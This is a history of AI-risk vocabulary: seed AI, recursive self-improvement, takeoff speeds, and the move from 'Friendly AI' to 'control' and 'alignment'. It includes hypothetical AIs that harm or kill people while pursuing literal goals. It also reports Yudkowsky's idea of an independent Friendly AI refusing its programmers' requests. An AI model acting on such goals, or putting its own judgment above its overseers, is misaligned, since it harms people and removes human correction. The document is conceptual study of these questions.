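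The older meanings are still in use. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff mainly in terms of economic growth, with output perhaps rising by 10–30% a year before accelerating further, and a fast takeoff in terms of changes in AI capabilities over days or hours. The first description resembles Christiano's and the second Bostrom's, so the two aren't really opposites. The textbook treats continuity separately, with a diagram of a takeoff that is both slow and continuous. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* still defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local.

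## From "seed AI" to "recursive self-improvement"

Yudkowsky's explanation of how an AI improves during a takeoff began with "seed AI", his name for an AI that its programmers design from the start to help build itself.

Yudkowsky was using the term "seed AI" by 2001, when he titled a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) "Seed AI and the Singularity". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account and later became his chapter in the 2007 Springer volume. He announced a draft by email on 21 April 2002, so the academic version came five years after the online one. In July 2006 he told a reader on SL4 that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the paper.

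### A mind that helps to build itself

Yudkowsky started by comparing AI programming with evolution. Humans evolved deliberate thought last, on top of much older mental systems that are poorly adapted to it. Programmers could instead build crude versions of all the parts a mind needs, get them working together, and then use the resulting intelligence, however slight, to improve the parts.

Yudkowsky held that an AI needs some general intelligence before it can help with its own development, so a seed AI could not be something tiny that grows into a mind by itself, as the word "seed" suggests. Most of the paper is about how to achieve that intelligence. He expected recursive self-improvement to follow once a seed AI was working, and warned that it was not a shortcut to building one.

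An AI might improve a memory system that its programmers wrote. If anything else then makes the AI smarter, including the programmers' work on another part, it may be able to improve the memory system again. These repeat improvements add little while the AI has worked on only a few of its parts. Once it has worked on most of them, one improvement might set off a long chain of others. Yudkowsky compared this to dominoes, where the result depends less on the first domino than on the arrangement of the rest.

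Yudkowsky called a seed AI a "strongly" self-improving process and human culture a "weakly" self-improving one, because the brains that produce culture have hardly changed. He didn't conclude that a seed AI's growth would be fast from the beginning, because it would start with very little intelligence, whereas culture started with human brains.

People would do most of the work for a long time. Yudkowsky divided it into four stages:

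1. The AI can tidy up code about as well as an ordinary compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.
2. It understands and improves a handful of its own parts, which hardly speeds up the project.
3. It does a significant share of the work, but nearly all overall progress depends on the programmers' creativity.
4. It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

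He then admitted that the list was visibly incomplete. The obvious next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, were taboo among AI researchers.

Later definitions left the programmers out. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes an AI that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", a description that fits none of Yudkowsky's four stages.

### A machine and a process

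"Seed AI" refers to a machine and a way of building it, while "recursive self-improvement" refers to a process. Either can exist without the other. If programmers design an AI to understand and rewrite itself, but it never finds a worthwhile change, it is a seed AI that does not recursively self-improve. If a company's engineers use this year's model to help train next year's, and next year's model helps them more, the process is arguably recursive even though nobody designed either model to understand itself.

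Yudkowsky had used both terms from early on. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit best known for its interest in nanotechnology, published a notice saying that his 2002 draft would discuss "recursive self-improvement and seed AI". He also used "Recursive Self-Improvement", the supposedly academic term, as the title of a blog post, which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* dates to 1 December 2008, the day before "Hard Takeoff".

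The older term, "seed AI", also remained in academic writing. Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement*. He credited the term to Yudkowsky and presented seed AI as a variation on the "child machine" Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a program built like a child's mind and then educated. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

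The comparison may help explain why "seed AI" fell out of use. Today's language models acquire most of their abilities through training, so in that respect they are closer to Turing's notebook than to Yudkowsky's carefully designed set of parts. "Recursive self-improvement" doesn't specify a design, so people could keep using the term when designs changed.

The surviving term, "recursive self-improvement," wasn't especially secure in 2013. Someone nominated its Wikipedia article for deletion that March, and the discussion ended without a consensus, according to *Talk:Recursive self-improvement*.

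### Yampolskiy's paper

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used both the old and new terms in the title of his 2015 paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Yampolskiy (2015) treated seed AI as the starting program, recursive self-improvement as what it does next, and the Singularity as the possible result. He cited Yudkowsky's papers and blog posts, and two messages from SL4, alongside journal articles on computational complexity.

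Yampolskiy distinguished three levels:

| Level | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Changes how its code looks without making it work better | A computer virus that disguises itself |
| Self-improvement | Tunes or adapts itself, usually without changing its basic method | A genetic algorithm, which breeds better solutions by trial and error |
| Recursive self-improvement | Replaces its basic method with better ones, and "gets better at getting better" | None known in 2015 |

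A program can work on its own code and still not reach the third level. One of his examples is a program for speeding up other programs, which somebody runs on its own code. The first run might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more runs there is nothing left to gain. The program gets faster, but it doesn't get better at finding improvements.

Yampolskiy also excluded buying extra hardware from recursive self-improvement. A system would have to invent a faster type of memory, because adding more of the same type doesn't make it a better inventor.

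His standard is inconsistent. He wrote that a true example would avoid diminishing returns, with improvements becoming "more substantial with time". That makes the disputed outcome part of the definition and excludes an AI that redesigned itself fifty times with gradually shrinking gains. But he later classified these systems by how many improvements they can make, and his simplest case makes only one fundamental improvement.

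Yampolskiy had similar trouble applying the term to work that involves people. In "direct" recursive self-improvement, the system makes all the changes itself. In the "indirect" kind, several AIs work together, or an AI works with human scientists. Yampolskiy thought scientists were already doing a limited version of this with ever better software tools, but he added that it isn't really self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same.

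Even a system working alone might not have a "self" to improve. If it replaces most of its code in each generation, it is arguably building a different system with the same goals. Yampolskiy suggested that "RSI" could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", which would avoid this problem. That name would also exclude improvements to chips, training data and anything else that isn't source code.

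He published much of the same material under plainer titles. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a conference paper, has a nearly identical abstract, but its title omits "seed AI" and "Singularity", as does the title of a companion paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. He may have been avoiding the forum words, but the new titles also suit the two shorter papers' narrower subjects.

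### What counts as an improvement

In June 2008 the programmer Matt Mahoney asked on SL4, *Is there a model for RSI?* He listed several reasons to doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was possible. One was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't produce a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a blog post about this kind of objection, warns that the word "complexity" can sound like an explanation when it isn't one.

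Another SL4 member, Peter de Blanc, gave a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quoted in a reply. In it, a machine copies itself but adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants form an infinite series of different machines. Only a finite number of machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so some descendants must be more complex. The objection is therefore wrong as Mahoney stated it. But the counterexample also shows that complexity is a poor measure of improvement, since model 5,000 is no better at anything than model 1.

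That September, in a message about "a model of RSI", Mahoney told the list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program. His formal paper followed in 2010. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Mahoney gave each program a numerical goal and defined improvement, roughly, as getting further towards the same goal in the same running time, rather than as a rise in complexity. A recursively self-improving program writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on forever.

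Mahoney proved that, under this definition, the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*, because anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can run the series to get program *n*. Writing *n* takes about 20 bits when it is a million and 30 bits when it is a billion. A billion generations of self-improvement would therefore add only about 30 bits of complexity, plus a constant.

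Yampolskiy concluded that such programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. That may be right for a program that receives no outside information, but most AI systems do receive it. Mahoney himself noted in his 2008 list that human brains can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, although the genes that specify them contain only about ten million. The proof also doesn't limit speed. If a program rewrites itself to do in a minute what used to take a year, its shortest description may hardly change.

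Yampolskiy put Mahoney's result next to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that gets only logarithmic returns on its work. Both involve a logarithm, but either could be true without the other, because Mahoney's result is about how long a description of the program must be, while Yudkowsky's example is about how much the AI gains from its effort.

Mahoney also doubted that an agent could produce a smarter one, since it would already have to be that smart. Yampolskiy turned a similar idea into an attempted proof. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn algebra, because a child who will eventually solve an equation could solve it already. The argument works only if "can solve" ignores how long the solution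 takes, but a self-improving AI would aim above all to save time.

Another difficulty Yampolskiy raised is harder to dismiss. Most changes make a system better at some things and worse at others. If one version plays better chess and the next plays better poker, somebody has to decide which matters more, and nobody knows how to test a general intelligence above the human level. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had avoided the problem with his "Gödel machine". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. This standard is probably too strict to be much use. Yampolskiy grouped the Gödel machine with exhaustive searches through possible programs, which he considered infeasible in practice.

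In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky referred readers elsewhere for replies to claims that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, such as those based on Gödel's theorem. He asked instead about returns on reinvestment, and by that standard an AI that designs better chips is improving, no matter how short its code is.

### The term in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that people often use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a hammer used to make a better hammer. The strictest covers only technology that has completely automated its own improvement.

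They decided to model "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. AI progress accelerates in this sense if it keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay the same. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They make the next algorithm easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Progress accelerates if

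**direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1**

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%. It also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7. A total of 1 gives steady exponential growth, so at 0.7 the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or computers. If AI becomes twice as useful for research, the 0.8 rises to 1.6, the total rises to 1.1, and growth accelerates with the same staff.

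The condition doesn't require removing human researchers. A laboratory's progress could accelerate with a constant number of them, while progress at a fully automated laboratory could slow down because new ideas were getting harder to find. Only the second laboratory would meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement.

The acceleration might also stop. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

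From the limited data available, they calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI, so the gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain.

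In a fuller version of the model, an AI company can also earn money, buy more chips and train a better AI system. Yampolskiy's rule about memory would exclude a system that simply bought more hardware, but here the purchase is part of a feedback loop that can help sustain the acceleration.

AI companies use the strict definition, at least at first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously" designing and developing its successor. They write that "we are not there yet", but later refer to "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests there is also a partial kind. The magazine Scientific American described the same idea as AI building its successors "with little human input", a looser definition because it allows some human involvement.

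In Anthropic's version, the "self" that improves is a series of products rather than a single AI that rewrites itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark imagines each version of the company's chatbot, Claude, building the next one.

Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

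Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in real research sessions. In 129 cases where the researcher had chosen poorly, another copy of Claude rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

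This is close to the third of Yudkowsky's four stages from 2002, in which the AI does much of the work but progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. Yudkowsky described projects dominated by people separately from those dominated by the AI, a distinction that the single term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to restore it by adding a word. In the paper's usage, recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents and computing infrastructure together, while "autonomous recursive self-improvement" is reserved for cases in which AI does most of the work with limited human direction. Anyone who uses the longer term still has to specify how much people do, and at which points.

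## From "unFriendly AI" to "uncontrolled" and "misaligned" AI

"Recursive self-improvement" describes how an AI might become powerful, but not how it would treat people afterwards. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" and "unFriendly" to describe that. He spent about 46 pages defining his vocabulary in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, where one usage example says that the first AI to go through a hard takeoff "had better be a Friendly AI".

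### What "Friendly" meant

Yudkowsky defined Friendliness as the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent. A Friendly AI does what you ask "as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else", and doesn't cause involuntary pain or death. He applied the term to any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. An AI could be Friendly without liking anybody, and he didn't mean that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

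One objection is that people disagree about what is benevolent. Yudkowsky answered that a clever arguer might twist the description of a computer mouse to fit a keyboard, but hardly anyone has trouble telling the two apart. If 95% of people agree that it would be bad for an AI to wipe out humanity, the programmers have at least one definite target. This argument works for extinction but doesn't help much when people want incompatible things. Yudkowsky thought programmers could get far more agreement than this minimum and spent much of the document explaining how.

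His definition of "unFriendly AI" didn't quite match. In the glossary, it is an AI not designed on Friendly AI principles, or one whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. If engineers who had never heard of these principles built an AI that treated everyone well, it would behave as a Friendly AI but still be unFriendly by this definition because of how it was designed.

Yudkowsky later changed his test for calling an AI "unFriendly". In 2008 he said that the term referred to final goals and behaviour. Later still, his LessWrong entry *Friendly AI* used "UnFriendly AI" only for an AI that specifically isn't aiming at humane objectives, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Under this definition, some things are neither Friendly nor unFriendly, and he gives the examples of a rock and a genie that considers only short-term objectives.

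### The capital letter and the missing malice

The capital F was meant to mark the word as a technical term. In October 2009, Zack M. Davis asked other editors on the talk page of the wiki entry *friendly artificial intelligence* to consistently capitalize the F in "unFriendly AI", because Friendliness in this sense differed from ordinary human friendliness.

Yudkowsky himself capitalized the term inconsistently. His 2001 glossary has "unFriendly", his list of frequently asked questions has "Unfriendly AI", and elsewhere he called an AI's destruction of the solar system "unfriendly behavior", entirely in lower case. Nobody can hear the capital letter in conversation. Readers who notice it can tell that the word has a special meaning, but not what it means.

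"UnFriendly" was the more misleading of the two words, because in ordinary English it suggests dislike. In Yudkowsky's examples, an AI doesn't need to dislike anyone to cause harm. In one of them, an AI is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It turns the whole solar system into computers to work on the problem, which kills everyone.

Yudkowsky distinguished two versions of this kind of story. In the "diabolic" version, a resentful servant deliberately twists its orders, like a devil who grants eternal life but leaves the customer to spend it in hell. In the "golemic" version, the servant doesn't understand its orders, like a golem that polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper. In 2001 he thought people brought up such stories far more often than the problem's likelihood and seriousness warranted. By 2008 indifference was central to his case.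 In a chapter for the Oxford volume on catastrophic risks, he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

An indifferent AI can be as dangerous as a hostile one, and it may be more likely, since nobody has to make it hostile. The wiki editors had this in mind when they discussed whether "unFriendly AI" needed its own entry. Vladimir Nesov thought it did. He wrote that the Friendly AI entry should explain how to make an AI Friendly, and the unFriendly AI entry should explain why "arbitrary AIs" are dangerous. For him, unFriendly AI was what people would get if they chose an AI's goals carelessly.

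### "Friendliness Factors"

Robin Hanson used "unfriendly" differently in "Friendliness Factors", his post of 16 November 2008 about what lets one competitor get far ahead of the rest. He originally advised readers on what to do if they feared the next big innovation would be "unfriendly", meaning it would let "one competitor severely dominate all others". He later rewrote the sentence, and the old wording is in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book only because Yudkowsky quoted it in a comment.

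Yudkowsky replied that this "simply isn't the way I use the word". He meant an AI's terminal values, the goals it pursues for their own sake, and its final behaviour. He said an AI could be more powerful than everything else in the world and still be quite Friendly, as long as it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. He asked whether Hanson had really thought "Friendly AI" was about dominance, since that would show "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and changed his sentence to say that a competitor's dominance forces people to worry about its "friendliness".

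Dominance and unFriendliness can each occur without the other. In his comment, Yudkowsky describes a dominant AI that is Friendly. In his 2001 document, he tells designers to assume that one unFriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity without ruling anyone.

Yudkowsky had also answered Hanson's reading in advance. Some people had told him that no Friendly AI would ever acquire enormous power. He thought they were confusing having absolute physical power with exercising it over other people, since an AI that had such power but never used it would, for practical purposes, not exist for us. He thought people distrust concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, which an AI need not share.

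The word itself may have been to blame for Hanson's mistake, since he probably knew roughly what Yudkowsky meant. The day before, in "Friendly Teams", he had asked whether the world should have worried about how "friendly" Engelbart's team of computer scientists would be if their tools let them take over, which is close to Yudkowsky's sense. A day later he wrote of an innovation that might itself be "unfriendly". This shift from the team to the innovation is easy to make with a familiar English word, because losing to a company that takes the whole market does feel unfriendly. It would have been harder with a word that has no everyday meaning. A journal reader who had never seen the term was at least as likely to make this mistake as Hanson, who was Yudkowsky's co-blogger.

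### The wording of the two 2012 chapters

In 2012 Muehlhauser published two chapters on these dangers in the same Springer volume. The chapter he wrote with Salamon contrasts a "controlled" intelligence explosion, which would benefit humanity enormously, with an "uncontrolled" one that could destroy everything we value.

"Misaligned" describes the AI's goals. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) begin with a machine too powerful for people to stop and warn of disaster if its goals "differ from ours". One proposed solution is to make the machine want what we want before it improves beyond our control. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a Friendly AI, but they describe it without using his term.

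This phrasing had sources besides the blogs. Muehlhauser and Helm quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1984 that it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of their makers'.

The chapter also replaces "machine superintelligence" with a new term, "machine superoptimizer". Muehlhauser and Helm objected to "intelligence" because researchers define it in many competing ways, it has been the subject of emotional controversies, and it has different associations in different cultures. They also cite surveys in which laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and see it as the opposite of being dishonest or unreliable. Laypeople may therefore expect a superintelligent machine to be honest.

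Muehlhauser and Helm cite the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall as an expert with similar expectations. Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminality is less common among people with high IQs. They reply that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever makes clever humans less likely to commit crimes. A superoptimizer is just very good at achieving its goals in many environments. If its goal is to make paperclips, its ability gives it no reason to stop making them.

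"Friendly" had the same kind of problem, since readers associate both ordinary words with a human personality. In 2011 Muehlhauser had advised that authors could use a new term if they explained what was wrong with the old one, and he did so here. But the new term didn't last. Bostrom called his book *Superintelligence* two years later, and even this chapter kept "Intelligence Explosion" in its title.

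### An AI that wants what it was told to want

Muehlhauser and Helm then use a golem, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. In their thought experiment, an unstoppable genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. The genie follows the principles to the letter and has no common sense.

A genie asked to maximise pleasure may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience there is. If it must minimise human suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone. If it must satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, which everyone can do without conflict.

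The genie isn't hostile, and it does exactly what it was told, so in that sense it is under control. The trouble comes from the principles it was given. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the most promising principles were based on ideal preferences. The year before, Muehlhauser had classed Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" as a theory of this kind.

### Testing the replacements on one case

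A different example shows more clearly what "uncontrolled" and "misaligned" each leave out. A landowner tells his AI to get him every farm in the country. It forges deeds, bankrupts anyone who refuses to sell and leaves millions of people without food. The AI never deceives him, understands exactly what he wants, and would stop at once if he told it to.

| Term | What it describes | Does the landowner's AI fail the test? |
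|---|---|---|
| Friendly | An AI's goals and behaviour towards everyone | Yes, because it hurts other people |
| Machine ethics | A field of research | The term doesn't classify machines, though people in the field would surely condemn this one |
| Controlled | Whether somebody can direct or stop the AI | No, because the landowner can |
| Having goals that match "ours" | A comparison with the goals of whoever "we" are | Yes if "we" are humanity, no if "we" are the landowner and his friends |
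| Beneficial | The AI's effects | Yes |
| Aligned | A comparison with the goals of some person or group | Not if the group is its owner, but yes if it is humanity |

"Controlled" is the worst of these terms because it doesn't indicate who is in control. The AI improves the landowner's life and ruins nearly everyone else's, so a controlled intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily benefit humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon presumably meant control by well-meaning people, but the word doesn't convey this.

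"Uncontrolled" is a poor translation of "unFriendly", because an AI that nobody could stop might still treat everyone well. Yudkowsky was trying to build something like this, and it was the best outcome he could imagine. He wrote that "the issue is creating a Friendly will, not controlling an unFriendly will". A finished Friendly AI would be independent of its programmers and would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. He compared it to Martin Luther King rather than to a tool.

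Bostrom used "control" more broadly in *Superintelligence*. His "control problem" is how the builders of a superintelligence can make sure it does what they intend. He discussed two kinds of method: limiting what the machine can do and shaping its motivations. The second kind would include most of Yudkowsky's work on Friendliness, so Bostrom's technical meaning leaves out much less of that work than the ordinary word does. Even so, he posed the problem from the builders' point of view and treated the choice of goals separately, so the landowner would have solved the control problem if he had built the AI himself.

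Calling an AI beneficial or not gives the right answer about the landowner's AI, but the word describes effects and leaves out goals. A program that predicts floods is beneficial although it has no goals concerning people. An AI with excellent goals isn't beneficial if a faulty sensor leads it to poison a reservoir. Yudkowsky could describe that accident more exactly, as an unFriendly action that an otherwise Friendly AI took because it was mistaken about the world.

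### Why people stopped saying "Friendly"

By this test, "Friendly" is better than any of the words that replaced it, because it covers both an AI's goals and how it treats people other than its owner. People who avoided the word mostly cited the impression it made on outsiders.

In the LessWrong discussion *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, one reader strongly objected to "Friendly" because it was a technical term that people were very likely to misunderstand. Another said the word worked well for people who knew the jargon but could sound unsophisticated to the newcomers the name was meant to reach.

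A third reader thought the misunderstanding was useful, because somebody who took "friendly" in its everyday sense would still get a fair idea of what the institute did. Another commenter replied that they might instead think of building androids to be friends with people, or of some kind of therapy. Even many people working on general AI didn't seem to realise that Friendliness was a problem, the commenter added, so they were unlikely to take the word well. The third reader conceded that it would be good to try the name on some laypeople first. Neither had evidence about how laypeople would react.

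Another commenter in the thread suggested "Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research", or CFAIR, and liked the idea of asking visitors how they would program "fairness" into a machine. The commenter later agreed that "Friendly" was undesirable on the whole and preferred "Risk Reduction". They thought "Safety" might also sound slightly unsophisticated.

The alternatives also had problems. "Institute for Machine Ethics" got some support, but one reader associated machine ethics with narrow AI, the kind that does one task, and another said that "machine" made people think of robots. The association with narrow AI matters because machine ethics can cover rules for a machine that dispenses medicine, while Yudkowsky was worried about machines that could overpower everyone.

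According to the old wiki definition on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly" and people frequently associate it with his particular proposals. A researcher who wanted safe AI but thought those proposals were wrong had another reason to use a different word.

### The case for keeping it

The word "Friendly" did sometimes appear in academic print. Yudkowsky used it in the title of his chapter "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", which appeared in the same Springer volume as Muehlhauser's two chapters. The editors also printed a reply by Colin Allen, who had co-written a book on teaching robots right from wrong. His title, "Friendly Advice?", plays on the word's everyday meaning.

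The term also appeared in the leading textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its 2009 edition reports Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, and recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns.

The textbook explains friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which is only half of what Yudkowsky meant. An AI that did nothing, to avoid harming anyone, would meet this description. In 2001 he had asked for an AI that also benefits people and tries to fulfil their requests. The textbook kept the term "Friendly AI", with its capital F, but lost part of its meaning.

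Muehlhauser and Bostrom also still used the term in 2014, when they argued publicly for "Friendly AI". But Muehlhauser had avoided it when he stated the danger in 2012, and Bostrom wrote of a control problem in his book. They seem to have chosen the word to suit the audience.

### "Aligned" with whom?

According to a note on the Alignment Forum, researchers replaced "friendly AI" with "AI alignment" from around 2015. Yudkowsky now calls "Friendly AI" an old term and uses the newer word to define it, as an advanced AI "successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values". He adds that the term now mildly suggests an AI that largely governs itself.

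An important advantage of "aligned" over "Friendly" is that its opposite, "misaligned," doesn't suggest anger. A newcomer can understand from the word alone that harm might come from a mismatch of goals.

But "aligned" is incomplete unless the writer says what the AI is aligned with. Yudkowsky says "humane values", which excludes the landowner's AI. People often leave this out. If they mean that an AI has the goals its makers intended, the landowner's AI is aligned, and a reader who expects alignment to protect everybody will be badly misled.

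A common complaint about "alignment" is that the word covers two different jobs: getting an AI to pursue the goals somebody has chosen, and choosing the right goals. The genie that painlessly kills everyone to end suffering fully achieves the goal chosen for it, but that goal was a disastrous choice, so people could reasonably disagree about whether to call the genie aligned.

Yudkowsky had separated these questions in 2001. "Friendship content" was about which decisions are correct, "Friendship acquisition" about building an AI that can learn this, and "Friendship structure" about building one that wants to learn it. He thought theorising about content was great fun, but "worse than useless" without a theory of the other two. These terms divide the problem more carefully than "alignment" does, but a newcomer would probably not guess that "Friendship acquisition" meant how a machine learns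 ethics.

The other complaint is that people use "aligned" both for a chatbot that follows instructions and refuses to help with crimes and for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI also covered a wide range of machines, but he warned against reasoning from the weaker ones to the stronger. He wrote that an AI that stayed Friendly with advanced nanotechnology would probably be Friendly if it ran a city's traffic lights, but that the reverse might not hold. He compared this to a bridge designed for tanks, which will also carry a minivan. A chatbot's good record with its customers is evidence about the weaker kind of system, and using "aligned" for both kinds makes it easy to forget that nobody has yet tested a superintelligence.

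## Whether academic wording won academic attention

Muehlhauser had hoped that academic writing would bring the Singularity Institute credibility, outside help and criticism. Academics responded to texts in the new vocabulary, but also to texts that kept the old words. Chalmers's paper, which had "singularity" in its title, drew one of the largest responses. The institute later gave up that word, partly because it had put off at least one AI researcher.

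### The replies to Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* planned two issues around Chalmers' paper. Awret, the guest editor, listed 14 replies in the first issue and announced 10 more for the second. The 25 writers included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

These numbers are weak evidence of spontaneous interest, because Awret solicited replies. He and Chalmers had agreed on the project at a party during a 2010 conference on consciousness, where Chalmers had given a talk on the singularity. Bostrom, Shulman, Hanson and Kurzweil also wrote replies, and all four already knew the subject.

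Chalmers had set out his argument in three premises. In his notation, "AI" is intelligence at the human level, "AI+" is greater than human, and "AI++" stands to humans as humans stand to ants. Critics could say exactly which premise they rejected:

| Premise | Critic | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI, within centuries | Greenfield | The brain doesn't work by computation, so people can't get AI by emulating it |
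| If there is AI, there will be AI+ within years or decades | McDermott | People may be unable to extend the method that produced AI, partly because breakthroughs in hardware are unpredictable |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within years or decades | Aleksander | Greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design |

The three premises Chalmers used probably contributed more to the discussion than any single term. He could have used them under the title "FOOM", and Greenfield and Aleksander could have made the same objections.

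In Awret's summary, nobody objects to the word "singularity". But at least six of the 24 replies are mainly about consciousness, personal identity or copying minds onto computers. Dennett, perhaps the best-known philosopher to reply, discussed Chalmers' view of consciousness instead of the singularity.

The replies also addressed a weaker claim than the one made on the blogs. Chalmers' conclusion would be true even if machines took fifty years to get from human level to AI++. Hanson, who had given a sudden takeover by a single AI less than a 1% chance, accepted all three of Chalmers' premises. A philosopher could therefore agree with Chalmers and still think FOOM was absurd.

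The critics had more trouble with the word "intelligence". The AI researcher Marcus Hutter thought people needed to define it better to make clear what an "intelligence explosion" was. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought such a definition would be hard to find, because information depends on its context. Changing "singularity" to "intelligence explosion" wouldn't have answered either of them, since it would have put the disputed word in the title.

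### The commentaries in *Singularity Hypotheses*

The Springer volume that contained Muehlhauser's two chapters also printed commentaries. Its online table of contents, headed *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 21 commentaries on 17 of the 19 chapters after the introduction. Eleven were by Hanson, Vinge, Kurzweil or someone with a chapter in the book. The volume brought in some outsiders, but about half of the commentaries came from people already taking part in the discussion.

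Three of the chapters allow a rough comparison, because they came from the Singularity Institute's circle and appeared in the same book in the same year:

- Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and got a reply from Hanson.
- Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about "machine ethics" and got a reply from the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú.
- Yudkowsky kept "Friendly" in his title and got Colin Allen's reply.

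Each chapter got one commentary, and the one on the chapter that used the old forum word "Friendly" came from an academic outside the circle of early AI risk writers. The word therefore didn't prevent an academic reply. This isn't good evidence that vocabulary makes no difference, because the editors presumably arranged who would reply to whom.

The book also had a part headed "Skepticism", with chapters called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". Muehlhauser had hoped that academic publication would make the institute look less like a cult, but in this volume academics published the claim that belief in the Singularity rests on faith.

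### Reviews of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book won both respect and objections. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) called the book's first three chapters the best survey of the material he had seen, but he thought most of the rest had serious flaws.

Davis first objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought the prediction of a quick takeoff depended on it. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's equation. Saying that an AI's intelligence grows a thousandfold in a week means little until somebody explains what it is to be a thousand times more intelligent. People who used the term "FOOM" had never been so directly open to this objection, because the word alone doesn't imply that anyone can measure intelligence, whereas Bostrom's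 equation gave an expert a definite claim to reject.

Davis also doubted that greater intelligence must bring greater power. Brains had grown enormously before humans appeared, without giving any animal power like ours. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

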